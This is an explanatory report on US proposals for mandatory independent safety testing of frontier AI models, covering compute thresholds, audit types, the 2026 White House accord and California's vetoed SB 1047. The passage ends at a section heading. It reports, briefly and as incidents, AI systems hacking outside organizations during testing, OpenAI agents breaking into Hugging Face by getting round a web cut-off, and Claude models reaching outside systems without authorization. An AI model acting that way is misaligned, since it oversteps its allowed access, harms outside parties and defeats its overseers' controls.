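# Mandatory Independent Safety Testing of Frontier AI Models in the United States: The Proposals and Their Arguments

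## What independent safety testing is and which companies it would cover

In independent safety testing, someone outside an AI company examines the company's models, or its precautions, for dangers to the public. As of early December 2026, no federal law in the United States requires it. The companies that train the most powerful models, usually called developers, allow outside testing mainly by choice and on terms they negotiate. Several bills in Congress would make it mandatory. The bills are hard to compare at first, partly because people use the word "testing" for different activities, and partly because each bill defines the companies it covers differently.

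### Frontier models and the computation threshold

The bills target frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models that exist. That description is too loose for a statute. A company also needs to know whether a law applies before it spends heavily on training, when there is no finished model to measure. Lawmakers have therefore settled on counting the additions and multiplications performed in training. A developer can estimate the total in advance from the number of chips and how long they will run.

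One bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets its threshold at more than 10^26 training operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need just under four months to reach it. Any later fine-tuning by the developer counts toward the total. The high threshold in American bills originated in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also uses 10^26, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes that threshold as deliberately high, to exclude routine commercial AI.

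The amount of computation used to train a model is only a proxy for how dangerous it is. As training becomes more efficient, models below the threshold can do what once required a model above it. As hardware gets cheaper, more companies cross the threshold with models that are no longer considered frontier. The FRONTIER Act addresses only the second problem, because it would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold but not lower it. The official would have to review the threshold at least every two years. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it, Biometric Update explains. European Union rules start from a lower threshold and let regulators designate smaller models directly, CSIS notes.

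Many bills also set a financial threshold, which exempts universities and small firms. A House discussion draft of June 2026 set it at $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by both revenue and AI spending, with heavier duties for the bigger ones. A revenue threshold could, however, exempt a start-up that has few customers but trains a frontier model with billions of dollars from investors.

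The proposals set thresholds based on computation and money rather than naming companies. The companies most likely to be covered are the five that CSIS lists as having testing agreements with the federal government: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Meta would probably be covered too.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the proposed testing looks for something narrower than harm from AI in general. The usual legal term is catastrophic risk, and the definition in the FRONTIER Act is a fair specimen. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

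- The model gives help that is not publicly available toward a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

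Because the definition requires a "single incident," a chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, could injure far more than 50 of them without meeting it. The state bills that CSIS compared set similar thresholds, between 50 and 100 deaths, whereas the EU also counts rights violations, disrupted infrastructure and environmental harm. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is broader than the House bill, and also covers "scheming behavior" by AI systems and serious erosions of civil liberties and competition, Biometric Update reports. The harms in the narrower definition are easier to test for, because a tester can design an experiment to check whether a model gives help with a pathogen, while it is much less clear what experiment would detect eroded competition.

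### Four things people call testing

A model evaluation examines what the model itself can do or tends to do. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of the cyberattack skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model starts from a software vulnerability and has to develop a complete working attack. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so those tests show what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards.

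A compliance audit examines the company, checking whether it has followed its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it measures and limits severe risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would report every year on whether the developer had "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

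In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether a company's precautions are good enough, regardless of what the company's framework requires. The assessor therefore needs a standard from outside the company. Under the FRONTIER Act, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. Applying this test is far more demanding than checking a company's records against its promises, and two competent assessors could disagree about the same model.

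Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until the government approves it, and the government needs some kind of evaluation to decide. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. The FRONTIER Act also provides for licenses, but those licenses go to the assessors, and a model would need no approval before release under the Act.

A company can follow its own safety framework and still release a model that may be dangerous. Suppose a company called Larkfield promises in its framework only that its staff will ask each model 20 multiple-choice questions about dangerous pathogens before release, and that it will hold back any model that gets all 20 right. If a new model gets 19 right, Larkfield can release it and still comply with the framework.

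A compliance auditor passes Larkfield because the questions, the score and the signature are all on file. An adequacy assessor reads the same files and fails it, because multiple-choice questions reveal little about whether the model could help an amateur troubleshoot a failed experiment, and the cut-off allows a model that can answer nearly everything on the list. Nobody has considered whether a thief could copy the model, or what Larkfield's own staff do with it. A model evaluation could provide some of the missing evidence, for instance by having volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. A licensing rule would have made Larkfield wait while an official considered all this, but without one, customers may well have the model before the assessor reaches a verdict.

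If the law requires only a compliance check, the easiest way to pass is to promise little. A company that promises fifty demanding steps and misses one has a deviation to explain, while Larkfield has none. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by having a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for frameworks and by adding adequacy assessments for the largest developers. The word "audit" can refer to either kind of check, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for both verifying what a company claims and judging its practices against outside standards.

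### Degrees of independence

A developer's own staff know its models best and have the easiest access to them, but they work for the company that wants to sell the product. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at organizations that test AI models, describe self-testing as companies "grading their own homework" and say it has a poor record in other industries.

Testing by a contractor whom the developer pays is one step removed from in-house testing. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually give outsiders confidential access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. For compliance audits, the FRONTIER Act would bar the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and would bar fees that depend on the result. But the developer would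 still choose the auditor, and those rules would not stop it from choosing a more agreeable one the next year.

Another proposed assessor is the independent verification organization, or IVO, a private body that the government licenses to assess developers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, stresses that the Commerce Department would set the technical qualifications and degree of independence an IVO must have. An IVO that goes easy on a client risks losing its license. Fathom, an organization that promotes IVOs, also wants them to compete so that they keep improving their methods. But competition could just as easily reward the IVO that gives its clients the least trouble. To address that danger, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who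 move between auditing and industry.

A government agency does not depend on the developer for its next contract. In the United States that agency is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its new name in June 2025, according to NIST. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most of the argument over the bills predates that change and refers to "CAISI". NIST describes the center as industry's primary point of contact in the government, which is an unusual role for an examiner. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on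 unreleased models, NIST says. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, so it cannot require anyone to submit a model.

A government tester can be independent of AI companies and still be subject to political control. A June 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and asked the White House to let it publish where possible. NIST released the Kimi K3 assessment about four weeks later, so any such order did not stop publication entirely. A law that relied on a government tester would have to settle who controls the results.

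Even an independent tester can do little without access. Most outside assessments today rely on publicly available information and products, according to Brundage and colleagues. They sort audits into four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, including the highest, at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

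### Four questions to ask of any proposal

Each of the proposals gives its own answers to the same four questions.

- Who tests? It may be a contractor, an IVO or a government agency, and it matters who picks the tester and who pays.
- What do they test? They may evaluate the model, check the company's compliance with its framework, or judge whether its precautions are adequate. Some proposals combine these.
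- When? Pre-deployment testing usually means testing before customers get the model, but damage can come sooner. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, recounts disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside organizations during testing. Some proposals therefore also cover a developer's internal use of a model. Results go stale, too: Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.
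- What follows from a bad result? The mildest answer is a published report. Stronger ones include fines, compulsory corrections, refusal of permission to release, or an order to stop. Under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

### The basic dispute over compulsion

Supporters of mandatory testing argue that a developer earns money by releasing a model, while much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on people who had no say in the release. Those people also cannot check the safety evidence because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. If testing is voluntary, the developer decides whether to give testers access, and developers with the most to hide have the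 most reason to refuse.

The main arguments against mandatory testing concern cost, delay and the state of the tests. Assessments take up expert staff, and a developer that has to wait for one may lose ground to a rival that does not. CSIS says the federal government worries that overregulation will chill AI development. The testing methods are also new. The government issued its first public draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives to someone attempting a task, only in November 2026. That draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 2027. A compulsory test that measures the wrong thing would cost money and give people false reassurance. Taylor, who helped set up the government's testing center, agrees that the capacity to check AI systems is falling behind their abilities, but he concludes that Washington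 should build public, standardized testing tools to close the gap.

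## Voluntary testing: company promises, agency agreements and the White House accord of 2026

Mandatory testing would replace the promises, agreements and informal requests that have accumulated since 2023 under two presidents. These voluntary arrangements have produced a good deal of testing, and the case for a law depends partly on how well they already work.

### From the 2023 promises to the agency agreements

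In July 2023 the Biden White House announced promises from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to test their models before release, partly with the help of independent experts. The Verge reported that they also promised to invest in cybersecurity, study discrimination and build a watermarking system to tell users when content is AI-generated. A company that broke its promises faced no consequences. Violations would also have been hard to detect, because the promise on testing did not specify a tester or a minimum test.

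President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers training models above the 10^26 threshold to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, their security and the results of their own red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defense. Testing by outsiders remained voluntary. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. One reason to write testing into a statute is that a new president can revoke a duty created by executive order.

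The agreements between developers and the federal institute now known as CAISI have lasted longer. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024, giving the institute access to major new models before and after their release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed. The agreements remained in place after the Biden order ended and the institute changed its name, perhaps because the government learns about upcoming models and the developers get free testing from people with security clearances.

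These voluntary arrangements do not form a single system. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law lists the White House commitments and the CAISI partnerships among the existing "building blocks." In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary on that proposal, Khan (2026) objects that these blocks share no definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. As a result, a reader could not reliably compare two companies' test results.

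It is also hard to say how free a developer is to refuse testing, because the government that asks for access is also a large customer. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that War Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted loosening its safeguards on military use, while the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several others. The dispute was not about testing, but any company deciding whether to turn down a federal tester would have noticed it.

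### The executive order of June 2026

The Trump administration's own testing policy began with an executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The White House had invited top AI executives to a signing in late May but abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed version allows up to 30.

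The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process with three steps.

1. The government develops a classified set of benchmarks for the cyberattack skills of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
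3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

Each step is voluntary for the developer. A sentence in the order also rules out reading it as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt pressured to wait could not sue based on that sentence.

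Some of the design is better than a computation threshold, because the NSA measures what a model can do. But the benchmarks cover only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside the process. The order also sets no minimum period of access, so "up to 30 days" could mean one day. It doesn't specify what happens if the government dislikes what it finds.

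### How the administration has treated particular models

The administration acted before the process was ready. On June 26, 2026, with more than a month of the 60 days left, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that officials had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model because of security concerns. Access was to be approved one customer at a time.

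By mid-July this looked like a general practice. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves. Anthropic, for example, had picked the handful of partners that first received its Mythos cybersecurity model. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government.

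A White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approves private companies' releases. That may be true legally, since no law requires approval. But a developer that holds a model back until officials have agreed to each customer is in much the same position as one that needs a license, without what a licensing statute would normally provide, such as published criteria, a decision deadline and a right of appeal. The MONITOR Act, one of the bills now before Congress, would put federal clearance into law.

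Officials have also restricted who else may test. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British government testers until the White House had taken steps to secure American systems, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle. If a model can find holes in American networks, it makes sense to patch them before more people use it. But the request put one voluntary testing arrangement at risk for the sake of another. OpenAI had named its partnership with the British institute as a building block only three months earlier.

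### A testing framework that the public cannot read

The agencies reviewed a near-final version of the voluntary framework with companies at the White House on August 4. Shortly before the meeting, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that outsiders still did not know how the review would work, which models counted as frontier or whether the framework was really voluntary. The White House had no plans to publish the document and would share it only with selected companies, according to Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finalized the framework in August and still not released it.

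*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models, which anyone can download and run. The exemption would spare small developers a burden they probably could not carry. It is also risky, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The case for testing before release is therefore stronger for open models than for closed models of the same ability.

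Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller companies were complaining about the secrecy. In September a coalition from the left and the right called for the rules to be published. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the firms that knew the rules were mostly large.

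Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, because publishing a cyber benchmark would let developers train their models to the test and might give attackers ideas. These reasons do not apply to the procedure, since a start-up could know who reviews a model, how long the reviewers have and what they may ask for without learning anything useful about hacking. As long as the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a company or the government has followed it.

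### The accord of September 29, 2026

The framework covers the government's access to models. A separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers the companies' own precautions. President Trump and six executives signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Reports in September identified Musk's company as xAI, but the White House later called it SpaceX in a statement.

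Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list, although Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI and Amazon made the 2023 promises. Nvidia is on it, though it is best known for the chips other companies use to train their models.

The text is about a page long and calls for four layers of control at any company that trains and deploys frontier models. Mascellino sets out the layers as follows.

- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
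- **An internal team** checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord says it "may eventually make sense" to turn the measures into law.

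This covers more than the June order, extending to biology and chemistry and to the period before release, when several of the recent accidents happened. The board committee is also a sensible addition, because managers under audit can easily ignore an auditor who reports only to them. How much it adds will vary by company. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can in effect replace the committee's members.

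Much of the accord describes what the companies were already doing. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that these existing practices did not always work. For instance, OpenAI had an internal mechanism for cutting a model off from the web, but the model behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, got around it.

The accord carries no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The signatories and officials seem to disagree about whether the accord is a first step or a finished job. Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility", which Basu reads as a claim that the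 job was done. Zuckerberg sided with Amodei, telling reporters that the accord was not the only thing the companies would ever do, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

### The deadlines set on December 3

The September text set no deadlines. At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3, the companies agreed on deadlines for "four central goals" of the nonbinding accord. Semafor reported this first, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes its report. The White House published the commitments that evening. The first two columns of the table below follow Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

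| Commitment | Deadline | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | Whether the team can delay a release |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | Who qualifies as independent, what the auditor may see, and whether anyone outside the company reads the report |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 | Which controls the roadmap must include |
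| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 | How high the minimum is, and who decides |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | What makes the committee independent |

Oddly, the companies are to hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the controls that those auditors will check. An auditor could use the month to help shape the standards, which might improve them, but it would then be partly checking its own work. As Stan points out, there is also no date by which an auditor must finish. A company that signs a contract on December 31 has met its deadline even if the audit is never finished.

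The auditor's role is also unclear. In September the task was to assess whether a company's controls work. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". The first description sounds like an audit of the company and the second like continuing evaluation of its models. These tasks need different skills, and few firms have both.

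Because the companies will set their own standards, the result will probably be a compliance audit, which a company can pass by promising little, as the imaginary company Larkfield did in the previous section. Outside standards are starting to appear. Deutscher mentions one for AI safety audits that the start-up AIUC released in 2025, with input from AI companies and more than 250 Fortune 500 executives. The signatories could adopt such a standard as their minimum, but they have not committed to doing so.

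Anthropic also made its own arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026 for embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. Embedding can solve much of the problem of access. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and see how staff respond to a warning, while a tester on a short contract may get only a few days with a nearly finished product. Embedding does less to ensure independence, because Anthropic is Accenture's client and people who spend months alongside a team tend to start seeing its problems the way the team does. The accord's signatories have not yet defined "independent", so it is unclear whether embedded evaluators would satisfy its third layer.

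### Promises kept and broken

The accord is too new to judge. There are three years of earlier promises to go on, and the record is mixed.

Developers have repeatedly given government testers access to unreleased models, though no law required them to. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published joint results from testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and a month later they did the same for OpenAI's o1.

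The failures mostly happened close to a launch:

- **May 2024.** OpenAI released GPT-4o, less than a year after promising the White House that it would test its models thoroughly. Employees said that July that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners.
- **March 2025.** Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. In 2023 it had promised public reports on significant new models. Google's defense was that the release was experimental.
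- **May 2025.** xAI missed its own deadline for finalizing a safety framework. It published one in August.
- **2026.** OpenAI executives called for faster testing of models, and adequate security checks did not take place, according to company emails seen by the New York Times and described by Duball. Staff had raised concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in. The newspaper published its report on September 29, the day OpenAI's president signed the accord.

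The last case is the most serious, because real damage followed. It is also the most useful for judging the accord, because OpenAI already had an internal safety staff, which is roughly what the second layer requires. The staff noticed the problem, but executives overruled them. An external auditor and a board committee might have made overruling them harder, if someone had told the auditor and the committee in time.

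Other incidents are weaker evidence about whether companies keep their promises. Mascellino writes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached outside systems from test environments without authorization, and that Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. Precautions failed in these cases, but a company can keep a promise to have precautions even if they fail. If anything, the disclosures count slightly in the companies' favor. They also show why it matters whether an outsider tests a control or only confirms that it exists.

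This list doesn't give a reliable failure rate, because broken promises come to light through leaks and lawsuits, while a confidential test that went smoothly may never be reported. On the other hand, most of the promises were so vague that a company could do very little and still claim to have kept them. The xAI case is clear only because the company had named a date. The December deadlines improve on the September text for the same reason. By February 2027 it should be possible to say which companies met them, if the companies name their auditors.

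From the record, I think promises work fairly well when they are easy to keep. They have been least reliable when a test could delay or block a launch, which is when a test is most likely to matter.

### The case for keeping testing voluntary

Defenders of the voluntary system have better arguments than Trump's appeal to morality, including speed. The administration went from an executive order to a finished framework in about two months, and from a signed accord to dated commitments in nine weeks. Congress has passed nothing. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said an earlier House task force's legislative ideas had been "rendered obsolete" by technical progress and that consensus was elusive. The comparison overstates the accord's achievement a little, since the companies produced only a schedule in those nine weeks, though a schedule in December 2026 may be worth more than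 a statute that takes effect in 2028.

Another argument for voluntary testing is flexibility. Khan points out that an agency cannot rewrite binding rules at will, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires public notice, a chance to comment and a reasoned basis for each change. That process could take longer than the interval between one generation of models and the next. A voluntary standard can change in an afternoon, but this also makes it easy to weaken. Khan regards open consultation as protection against companies capturing the body that sets their rules.

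Another argument for waiting is that testing is immature. Khan argues that many of the evaluation methods a mandatory regime would need do not exist yet, and neither does a body of certified assessors. If so, a law passed today would require companies to buy testing that nobody can properly supply. A year or two of voluntary audits could train assessors and expose bad methods while mistakes are still easy to correct. I find this the most persuasive argument for waiting, though it supports a delay rather than permanent self-regulation.

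The argument that voluntary testing gives testers better access is harder to assess. Developers hold the models, the computing power and most of the people who understand them. According to Duball, Trump told reporters that it is very hard for an outsider to come in and examine such complex systems. A developer that trusts its tester may remove a model's safeguards for the test, volunteer a worrying result and lend an engineer to explain it. If every finding could lead to a fine, the same developer might route each request through its lawyers and hand over only what the statute requires. A badly drafted law could well have that effect, but a statute can require access to models without safeguards and protect companies that report their own problems.

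A company that breaks a voluntary promise can still face legal action. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and a public commitment to hire an independent auditor might support such a case. Duball notes, though, that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with AI's bad actors. Companies can also be sued privately, and OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take robust liability and regulation, along with a change in the competitive race between developers, because the public suffers the consequences of their unsafe decisions. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and a court can award damages for a break-in much more easily than for a large loss of life.

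## California's vetoed SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

State legislators tried to make outside checks mandatory before Congress took up any of its current bills. In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California and New York then enacted weaker laws without audit requirements, and in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to enact an audit requirement. The Illinois audits start in 2028, so no American developer has yet undergone an audit required by a frontier AI law.

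### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A state agency would have updated the computation thresholds every year from 2027, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

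The bill's "critical harms" resembled the catastrophic risks in today's bills. They included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to include a testing procedure and be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the company had followed it. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer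 could not release the model or put it to use.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation. SB 1047 would not have required a risk assessment for an evaluation alone, an exception that probably looked harmless in 2024. The bill's security and shutdown rules would have applied, because they took effect before training.

The audit clause was broader than the label "compliance audit" suggests. An auditor had to check the developer against all of these duties, including the duty to take "reasonable care" and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That would be hard to do without judging whether the precautions were good enough. Larkfield, the imaginary company whose safety framework required only 20 multiple-choice questions, could have shown that it followed its protocol and still failed the audit.

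The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and reported on any violations and on the developer's internal controls. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the report and give the state attorney general the full version on request. The clause did not specify what made an auditor independent, and state regulations would have governed how auditors worked.

SB 1047 did not require an outside review of a model before its release. It required an annual audit, and the developer had up to 30 days after a model went into use to submit a signed statement of compliance.

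SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For any model trained from scratch, those maximums would have been at least $10 million and $30 million. The fines would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer skipped its audit but caused no such harm or threat, the attorney general could have asked a court to order the audit but could not have collected the fine.

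### Supporters, opponents and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to Wikipedia's article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported it because they thought the risks were serious and the requirements modest. Elon Musk also supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

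OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation and threatened California's place as the global hub of AI. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that it would hurt academic research and open models.

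According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made. That was only partly true. In 2023 several companies had promised the White House that independent experts would help test their models, but they had not agreed to a yearly audit or any penalty.

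Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He wrote that it used cost and computation instead of a system's actual risks, although smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. Regulating only the largest models might therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

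Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he said the state had a role. He did not mention the audit clause.

Newsom's point about smaller models was good, and it has become stronger as training has grown more efficient. But it is a reason to cover more models, which would have brought in more of the small developers many opponents wanted to protect. Wiener made a similar complaint. In his response, quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, he said Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

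The point about high-risk settings is less convincing for this kind of harm. Someone seeking help with a pathogen could use the same general-purpose chatbot that other people use to plan meals, so the setting where a company deploys a model is a poor indicator of how it could be misused. Most of the bill's duties also applied to the model as a whole, so a developer would not have had to repeat them for each basic function.

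### Would it have burdened start-ups, universities and open models?

This objection does not hold for universities and most start-ups, because the bill's spending thresholds were so high. The bill would have applied to a university laboratory only if it spent more than $100 million training a model from scratch, or more than $10 million fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. In 2024 the companies that could plausibly spend $100 million on one training run were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and perhaps a few others with very rich backers. The bill had no revenue threshold, so it would have covered a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no customers, but such a company could afford an auditor.

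Because a model had to exceed both the computing and cost limits, falling computing prices would have narrowed the bill's coverage. Chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second need about 28 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations. The bill would have covered that training run at $4 an hour, or $111 million, but not at $3 an hour, or $83 million, although the model would be no less capable. This is a defect, but it favors smaller developers.

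The cost of compliance is hard to estimate because nobody has yet bought an audit under a law like this. A hypothetical $5 million a year for the audit and paperwork would be a twentieth of the cost of the cheapest model trained from scratch that the bill covered. It would be half the cost of the cheapest covered fine-tuning run, so a start-up building on someone else's model would have felt it more. The demands on senior safety staff, who are scarce even at rich companies, might have been a bigger burden than the expense.

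The objection is strongest for open models. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies that the developer still controlled, so Meta would not have had to switch off a model running on someone else's computer. But the bill also required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies would not pose an unreasonable risk, and to consider in their testing what people might do to the model after release. Since users can strip the safeguards from an open model, a developer that found a dangerous capability might have had no lawful way to release the model openly.

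Few open models would have faced that test at first. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model when the bill passed, which is well under half the threshold. Later models would have crossed the threshold. Academics and start-ups that build on free models could then have lost access to the best ones, even if the bill never applied to them. That worry is more plausible than the one about the cost of an audit. How much it counts against the bill depends on how dangerous those models turn out to be.

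### How California and New York ended up without audits

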